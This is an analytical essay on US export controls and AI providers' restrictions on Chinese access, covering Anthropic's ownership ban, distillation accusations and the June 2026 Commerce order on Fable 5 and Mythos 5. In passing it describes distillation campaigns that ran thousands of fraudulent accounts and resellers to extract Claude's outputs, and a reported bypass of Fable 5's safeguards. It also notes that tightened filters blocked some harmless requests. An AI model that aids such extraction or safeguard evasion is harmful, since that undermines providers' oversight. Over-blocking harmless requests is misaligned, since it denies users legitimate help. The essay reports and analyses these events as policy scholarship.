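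OpenAI's country list appears to have barely changed between June 2024 and June 2026, five months after the H200 rule. It apparently had 188 entries on both dates, and mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau were missing both times.

Saudi Arabia may be an exception. OpenAI appears to have added it between those dates. If it did so after May 2025, the timing would fit a link with chip policy, but the exact date is unclear.

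Google's decision to open access in Hong Kong is the only clear case of a provider relaxing a restriction on access from Chinese territory soon after the US eased its chip controls. Google kept its API closed there, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not follow.

On 7 May 2025, OpenAI offered in *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* to help foreign governments build AI data centres. Six days later, Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips such projects could import. Chip controls matter much more to a company that wants to build data centres in other countries than to one that sells access from data centres it already has.

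### How much the comparison can show

One objection to this comparison is that chip rules and model access are separate matters. A provider that refuses Chinese customers has no particular reason to reconsider because Nvidia can sell more chips in China. The Diffusion Rule did not restrict API access, so dropping it did not legalize any API sales. Its control on model weights was more relevant to the providers' business, but that control never took effect, so there is no period of enforcement to compare with what came after.

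The objection is right about legal requirements. The text of the rules had already settled that question, and the comparison over time adds little.

The comparison is more useful for judging whether providers were anticipating controls. In 2024 Lu suggested that OpenAI saw controls spreading from hardware to software. The January 2025 control on model weights seemed to confirm this, but Commerce abandoned it four months later. A company that had blocked China mainly because it expected such controls then had a reason to reconsider, but OpenAI kept its block and Anthropic added a new restriction.

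However, Washington sent mixed signals. On the day in May 2025 that Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it also promised a replacement and warned about Chinese AI training. In January 2026 BIS eased controls on H200 sales, and the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. A provider that feared controls on remote access would have had little reason to worry less, even as chip controls eased.

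In January 2025 the US government set new limits on chips for a middle group of about 150 countries, most of which had no part in its rivalry with China. No provider is known to have withdrawn from these countries, and OpenAI's 2026 list of supported countries includes Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence that providers did not simply copy US chip policy into their own country lists, although BIS had made it easy to keep the two separate by saying that APIs were unaffected.

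### Which relation fits

The chip controls did not require any provider to refuse API customers. If Commerce had enforced the Diffusion Rule, its control on model weights would have forced American companies to refuse some requests for copies of their best models, for example from a Polish cloud company.

Companies' refusals to serve China are better explained by worries they shared with the government than by anticipation of new rules. The refusals continued after the government loosened controls twice, as one would expect if they came from lasting worries about military use and copying. BIS still had worries too, since the H200 rule excludes military buyers and requires checks on remote users. The government had decided that selling some chips under these conditions was worth the risk, and Kessler argued that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

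This reading does not easily explain why Washington and the providers reached opposite decisions about some of the same companies. In 2026 the US government allowed ByteDance to buy H200s, while Anthropic refused to sell it access to Claude. The providers may simply have taken the security risk more seriously. But they also had a commercial motive, independent of US controls, because a Chinese AI company with access to Claude could use distillation to build a competing model. Nvidia had no such motive, since a Chinese AI company that buys its chips is only a customer.

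## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic decided access mainly by location, as OpenAI still does. It did not sell Claude in China, but a Chinese company could open a subsidiary in Singapore and buy access there. On 4 September, Anthropic changed its terms to also exclude any organisation "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from a place where Claude is unavailable, wherever that organisation operates. Anthropic said this includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

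The ban took effect immediately and also applied to customers who buy Claude through a cloud company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* quotes Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked in China for 15 years, calling it the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major US AI company.

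### How the ownership test works

Suppose Lanhe, a fictional electronics company in Hangzhou, owns 80% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 70% of a software business in Singapore. Lanhe's indirect share of the Singapore business is 80% of 70%, or 56%. That is more than half, so the business can't use Claude, even if it has no staff or customers in China.

If the Dutch company sold some shares and kept 60% of the Singapore business, Lanhe's indirect share would fall to 48%, but Lanhe would still control the business through the Dutch company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count shares through a chain of companies, but its broader wording about control would probably still exclude the business.

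The test depends on Anthropic's list of supported countries, so it doesn't apply only to Chinese-owned companies. Read literally, it also bars a French company from using Claude if its parent is in Mali, because Mali is not on the list.

The 50% figure refers to shares held by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, so it doesn't obviously cover a start-up in Singapore owned by a Chinese citizen who lives there. The Treasury's investment rules are stricter on this point because they count shares held by Chinese citizens.

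### Anthropic's reasons and what the ban cost

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. This argument is weaker for API access than for model weights, because a Chinese-owned customer in Singapore never holds a copy of Claude that the Chinese state could force it to hand over. The state could still demand Claude's outputs, or software the customer had built with them.

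Anthropic also worried that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products for the Chinese military and intelligence services. A year later it published evidence of military use. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes one user in China who drafted specifications for a system to defend ships against torpedoes. Another developed about 16 software modules for attacking air defences, and their default scenario at one point contained 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked the second user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

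These cases make the military worry more credible, but they provide little evidence about foreign subsidiaries because both users were in China, where Anthropic's location rule already barred them.

Anthropic's third reason was distillation, and it said that Chinese-owned customers could use its models to advance their own AI and compete with companies in the United States and allied countries. This is partly a national security argument, but Anthropic is one of the companies that would face the competition.

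An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue and accepted that competitors would take some of the business, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Giving up this revenue makes Anthropic's stated reason for the ban more believable. However, Anthropic had just raised $13 billion and could afford the loss, and it might have expected to lose more in the long run if customers copied its models.

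### BIS's 50% rule

BIS published its own ownership rule, the Affiliates Rule, on 30 September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Until then, a legally separate subsidiary did not come under export restrictions just because its parent was on BIS's Entity List. The rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed parties.

Several listed owners can reach the threshold together. If two companies on the Entity List own 30% and 20% of a third company, the rule covers the third company, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. The rule also counts shares held by companies that it already covers. If Lanhe were on the Entity List, the Dutch holding company would be covered, so its whole 60% stake in the Singapore business would count.

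| | Anthropic's ban | BIS's Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ownership counts | Any company headquartered in an unsupported region | Companies on the Entity List or BIS's military end-user list, and some parties under sanctions |
| Threshold | More than 50% | 50% or more |
| Control with a smaller share | Covered if it comes from the ownership structure | Not automatically covered |
| Subsidiaries in the United States | Covered | Not covered |
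| What the subsidiary loses | Use of Claude | Supply of controlled items without a licence |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |

The similarity between the two tests isn't good evidence that Anthropic was anticipating the BIS rule, because BIS modelled its test on one the Treasury's sanctions office had used for years, and any lawyer drafting an ownership rule would probably have started there. Most Chinese companies are not on the lists BIS uses, so Anthropic's ban covers far more subsidiaries. The BIS rule also would not have stopped Anthropic from selling API access to a listed company's subsidiary, because BIS did not then treat that access as an export.

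The rule was in effect for about six weeks. In November 2025, BIS suspended it for a year after President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea and agreed a trade deal. In return, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). On 9 November 2026, with the trade truce extended, BIS added two months to the suspension. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has neither withdrawn nor substantially changed the rule, so its requirements will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

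Anthropic kept its ban throughout. If it had adopted the ban because it expected the government to impose a similar rule, the suspension would have been a good time to reconsider.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

None of Anthropic's three main American competitors has publicly adopted an ownership test. Google and OpenAI both sell to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI said it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and monitor for misuse. Google also has a policy against distillation, but it argued that skilled users can get around geographic limits, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*.

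The sales were legal, although the parent companies are on a Pentagon blacklist. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies such as ByteDance.

Faced with the same risk, OpenAI judges a Chinese-owned customer by what it does, as when it suspended users linked to Alibaba, while Anthropic excludes the customer in advance. OpenAI's approach is fairer to a subsidiary that has done nothing wrong, but it depends on catching distillation while it is happening, and by then the customer may already have collected a lot of data.

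### Enforcement

Some Chinese companies kept using Claude after the ban. The Financial Times found in July 2026 that employees of ByteDance and Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, still had access. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported that the routes included foreign subsidiaries, personal subscriptions and cloud providers. These arrangements reportedly broke Anthropic's terms of service but not US or Chinese law. If a US control had required the ban, Anthropic would have had a legal problem as well as a breach of contract.

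Anthropic responded by improving its detection of users in China and closing accounts. It has also reportedly asked users of suspicious accounts to verify their identity, in some cases with a government-issued document.

Much of the remaining access goes through resellers, which buy access in bulk and pass on their customers' requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it said fraudsters exploited most often.

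Anthropic can't see who a reseller's customers are, so an ownership test is hard to apply to them. The ban works best against companies that buy under their own names, which are also the least likely to be hiding anything.

### Accusations of distillation in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and a response, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

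DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at about 150,000 exchanges. In some of them, DeepSeek asked Claude for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably using the answers to train its own models to avoid censored topics, which Chinese chatbots must do to pass the government's security assessment.

OpenAI had made similar accusations to US lawmakers earlier that month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026). In September, Anthropic published larger figures and named seven companies. Its counts for five of them cover periods of very different lengths, so the table also gives a daily average.

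| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu AI | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

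The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. The totals come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

Not every exchange with Claude produced training data. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's written-out reasoning to train its Qwen models and also used Claude to develop its own training infrastructure. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported that Moonshot secretly passed about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the answers to the customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi.

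The counts rose steeply between February and September, which suggests that the ownership ban did little to stop determined laboratories, though some of the increase may be due to better detection.

Technical defences may have worked better. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. The safeguards also required some developers to update their software, and Anthropic's filters could block harmless requests, though in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

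### What the US government did

The government took up the issue publicly after the companies did. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) of distilling American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

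Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies said DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used the newer models to train later versions of its own, but then the advisory's dates are wrong.

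The agencies urged American companies to detect suspicious use, share intelligence and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. They also recommended stronger identity checks on accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic listed similar defences in February. The advisory was not binding, and its three main recommendations did not include refusing Chinese-owned customers.

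China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound". Shepard reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) that members of Congress were considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy American models unfairly.

### Objections to the ban

Worries about compelled cooperation explain the breadth of the ban better than the objection that Anthropic was protecting its business and calling it national security. Its announcement did mention competition, and a copied model could take customers from Claude anywhere in the world. But the ban also excludes companies that are unlikely to train a rival model, such as a Chinese-owned hotel group or furniture maker, and protection from copying doesn't easily explain why Anthropic gave up those sales. Anthropic may also have wanted a simple rule that its staff could apply without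 investigating each customer.

The ban also harms people who pose no obvious risk. An engineer in Singapore can lose a work tool because their employer has a shareholder in Hangzhou, and an honest user whose account looks suspicious may have to send Anthropic an identity document. The agencies' advice to alter responses secretly could make this worse, since a wrongly suspected customer would get poorer answers without knowing why. Anthropic replies that a company's legal exposure to the Chinese state doesn't depend on its staff's good intentions. This supports caution about sensitive work, but it is a less convincing reason to stop a hotel group from using Claude for customer emails.

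Another objection is that refusing Chinese customers encourages them to build and buy Chinese models. AFP's report on the ban said the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China had spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Cook thought the ban's immediate commercial effect might be modest, partly because Chinese companies were already choosing local AI. The Decoder expected the ban to matter in China only if American models pulled far ahead through much larger training runs.

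Later events partly answer this objection. Ant and ByteDance employees kept using Claude in 2026 although several capable Chinese models were available, so those models were not full substitutes for them. If the agencies are right that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, cutting off access would slow them down. But EconoTimes points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

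### A company that asked for stricter controls

In the September 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it would continue to advocate strong export controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called publicly for technology sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek's success early that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

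Three months after the ban, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips was the most important factor within US control that could let China close the gap in AI. In this testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he urged the administration not to allow sales of chips like Nvidia's H200. He also described Anthropic as the only frontier AI company that refused majority-Chinese-owned customers worldwide, and said American models should not power Chinese-controlled AI platforms. President Trump approved H200 sales later that month.

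In February 2026, Anthropic used distillation as an argument for chip controls. Some observers had taken the progress of Chinese laboratories as a sign that the controls were failing. Anthropic replied that this progress depended significantly on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. The argument is plausible, but it also suggests that chip controls alone can't protect an American lead if laboratories can collect training data through an API.

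Anthropic had a commercial interest in persuading the US government to require every provider to refuse Chinese-owned customers, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would then lose sales that Anthropic had already given up. That interest doesn't make Anthropic's security argument wrong, and the company was at least consistent in following the rule before asking the government to impose it on others.

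### Which relation fits

No control required the ban, since OpenAI and Google openly and legally sold to the kind of customer it excludes. The prospect of future controls does not explain the ban well either. Anthropic may have expected the Affiliates Rule, but its ban was much broader and continued after BIS suspended the rule. Anthropic also campaigned for controls, which a company trying to avoid trouble with them would have had little reason to do.

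The ban and the US government's ownership rule are best explained by a shared worry about Chinese military use of American AI. Anthropic and the government also both later took action against distillation. The government gave the worry less weight, suspending its rule to secure rare earth minerals, while Anthropic kept its ban despite losing revenue.

Anthropic probably imposed the ban partly for commercial reasons independent of US controls, since distillation would threaten its sales even if Washington had no security concerns about China. The breadth of the ban suggests that it also had other motives.

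Anthropic may in turn have influenced the government. It restricted its own sales first, then cited the ban when it asked Congress for tighter controls on others. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models.

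## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from serving customers the company wanted to keep, whereas in the earlier cases providers had turned away customers whom US export rules allowed them to serve.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards against misuse and sold it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that led Anthropic to take both offline.

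### From the first letter to the end of the controls

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, so it bound Anthropic alone. Anthropic needed a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Lutnick included deemed exports, so the requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

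Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. That evening it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, and left its other models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the finding minor, but the government treated it as serious.

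Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department the following Monday. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, in which he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Although the two products share a model, Anthropic on paper still needed a licence for its foreign engineers to work on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

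Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

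Anthropic says it will let officials test a new model and its safeguards before a broad release if the model significantly advances capabilities that matter for national security. It also says it will assign staff and computing power to joint research. By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's filters, so they also blocked more harmless requests.

### The government's reasons

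Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence for this. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter lacked specific details of the national security concern.

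People on the government's side explained the order differently in public. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the reported flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described export control as a reluctant last resort. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

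Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

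According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, the evaluation Kessler described supported him less than he suggested. But strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, and neither side has published enough for an outsider to judge.

The conditions for lifting the order fit Sacks's explanation better than Lutnick's. Commerce asked Anthropic to manage the models' risks and work more closely with the government, but none of the conditions restricts which foreigners may use the models. If particular foreign users had been the main danger, Commerce would probably have asked for stricter checks on customers.

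### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on a regulation and on section 4817 of ECRA, which covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1) lets Commerce place interim controls on them. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The regulation, section 744.22 of the EAR, restricts exports to military intelligence agencies in certain countries, and exports that would support their work. Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with such users.

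BIS has often sent is-informed letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment. These letters usually concern particular customers in China, and BIS often follows them with a public rule, as the law and policy forum Just Security notes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic had the same form but covered every foreign customer.

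The order was also stricter than the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required no licence for API access or for letting foreign engineers in the United States work with the weights. Under the June order, Anthropic needed a licence for both.

### Whether using a model is an export

BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud computing had treated remote use of software as a service not subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown notes on Mondaq that the opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

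*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, makes the most detailed argument against the order. The order covered sending the model abroad and releasing it to a foreign person. Ordinary API use does not send the model anywhere, so Commerce needed to show that API use releases something. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, and that potential access does not count. Fable 5 customers never see the model's weights, design or source code.

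Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so large-scale use amounts to release. The essay compares this to the EAR's treatment of object code, the version of a program that computers run, which is translated from the source code programmers write. A skilled person can, with difficulty, partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, distillation should not make API access a release.

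This comparison is persuasive for ordinary customers. It is weaker for the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of exchanging millions of messages with Claude, because they were already copying it on a large scale. But Anthropic's terms already barred those laboratories, and the order applied equally to a Canadian who asked a single question.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested a better argument for the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which separates the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The EAR define technology partly as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If a model gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, its answer could itself be technology, and Anthropic would have released it. BIS had allowed for this possibility in 2014, when it warned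 that cloud software might sometimes export technology.

On this theory, Commerce could restrict dangerous answers, but most answers are translations, summaries or ordinary code. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign use would need a preventive justification: that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could be trusted. Lutnick also placed the control on the models and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build.

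Anthropic's foreign employees are an easier case for the government because some of them work directly with the weights, which Rozenshtein regards as the clearest example of technology under the EAR. But enforcing the order against them could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, so the government gave up part of its strongest legal claim while keeping the doubtful one over Fable 5's customers.

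In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. That is a good reason for Congress to give BIS power over model access, but it does not establish that BIS already had that power. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January on the assumption that BIS lacked it.

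Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software already widely available to the public. This defence would have been awkward to combine with the main objection, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic has not distributed it to the public either.

Other laws would not have given the government a stronger legal basis. The emergency powers behind many sanctions can cover cloud services, and OFAC has used them against Russia. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from those powers, and Fable 5's answers arguably qualify. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have used a temporary category on its control list and published the technical features that put a model in it. Every developer would then have known whether the control applied to its models.

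### The named countries and the missing criteria

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to control exports to Canada and Britain, which are not the sort of countries it describes. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

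A narrower order would have changed little, however, because Anthropic's own terms already excluded customers in China and Russia. Commerce may have written a broader order because a Russian officer could pose as a user in Canada, though it did not give this explanation. When Britain asked for an exemption, the government refused, and an official called exempting any country "completely illogical". Refusing all exemptions makes sense if the government was worried about what the model might do for any user, but the military intelligence rule was then an odd choice.

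Commerce also published no criteria for deciding when a model was too dangerous to export. The technology newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, criticised the lack of formal testing and agreed thresholds. It is easier to defend keeping the tests secret than the standard. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has long published figures such as the strength of controlled encryption in its export rules, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

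On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standard he had applied and what the criteria were for restoring access. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before controlling the models as an emerging technology.

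Kessler confirmed in July that no interagency review had taken place. He said none was required, because BIS can send an is-informed letter without the sign-off from other departments that a licence application involves. His explanation addresses whether section 744.22 required a review, but not whether the separate process in section 4817, which Lutnick had also cited, applied to the interim controls.

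### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic obeyed the order, so the legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, used Fable 5 to build its product and had Canadian developers working from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, naming Lutnick among the defendants.

Legion said the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind during a suspension cannot catch up, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the government could later use the same power against other AI companies such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US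 over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

Legion mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were exempt as informational materials. The second argument looks weaker, because that exemption limits the emergency powers behind sanctions, and Lutnick had relied on ECRA instead.

The lawsuit ended without a decision on these questions, including whether API access is an export. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims days after the government withdrew the order. By then Legion had regained access to the model and had little to gain from continuing.

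Anthropic had a good legal argument but strong reasons not to sue. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought the company would probably win if a judge considered the substance. But a lawsuit could have ended the talks and looked like a declaration of war on the White House. Negotiation restored access in less than three weeks, faster than most lawsuits reach a decision.

### What the letter required and what Anthropic could not do in time

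Lutnick's letter did not order Anthropic to cut off access for Americans in the United States. The table is based on Lutnick's assumption that using the models counts as an export.

| User | Licence needed? | Why access ended on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Anthropic could not check nationality in time |
| Indian citizen with US permanent residency, in Seattle | No | Anthropic could not check residency status in time |
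| Indian citizen on a temporary work visa, in Seattle | Yes, as a deemed export | The letter |
| Canadian developer in Toronto | Yes | The letter |
| US citizen living in Berlin | Probably, because the letter covered "any destination worldwide" | The letter |
| Foreign engineer on Anthropic's staff in California | Yes, as a deemed export | The letter |

Legion fell into two of these categories. Its Canadian developers lost access to Fable 5 because of the letter, while its American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

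Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because it would not have stopped an Indian engineer in the United States on a work visa or anyone abroad using a VPN. Anthropic needed to know each user's citizenship or immigration status, which companies do not normally ask for when someone opens an account. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the Washington think tank R Street, adds that an American could still have asked the model a question and forwarded the answer to a foreigner.

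Getting licences would have been no quicker. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* points out that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals affected. No company could list every user of a public chatbot, and what each one uses it for, on a Friday evening.

Anthropic's explanation is convincing for that evening but less complete for the next two weeks. The company could perhaps have extended the identity checks it reportedly uses on suspicious accounts and restored Fable 5 for Americans who proved their status. That would have been slow and intrusive for a product with so many users, and the work would have been wasted if the talks succeeded quickly. Reddie also notes that a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose, since it made the order's harm visible to American customers. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive.

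Mythos 5's few, known customers had foreign employees, though their small number should have made users easier to sort by nationality than Fable 5's. Lutnick's second letter exempted those employees along with their employers, so Anthropic restored access for the listed organisations without having to check individual nationalities.

The government may have wanted the complete shutdown. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that evening, "This means we can't have the model out." Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the call, but it fits Sacks's claim that officials had already asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model.

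If the report is right, the loss of access for Americans was a side effect of the letter's wording but not of Lutnick's intentions. Export law gives Commerce power over what reaches foreigners, but does not let it recall a product from an American customer. The order achieved the same result without that power, because Anthropic could comply in time only by shutting down the models.

### Whether the government singled Anthropic out

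In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Relations were still hostile when Lutnick wrote to Amodei. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

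On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally in the Pentagon dispute, out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling supports the suspicion that some officials wanted to punish the company, but it concerned the Pentagon's measures rather than Commerce's letter.

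In a parallel case, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington found on 25 September that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security when it excluded Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling establishes why Lutnick acted in June.

Other evidence suggests that the order was not a vendetta. Two weeks after the first letter, OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from this that Anthropic's case was not special. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a government worried about hacking had a reason to look at Anthropic first. And according to a person close to Anthropic, officials tested and approved Fable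 5 before its release, which they would be unlikely to do if they were looking for an excuse to block it.

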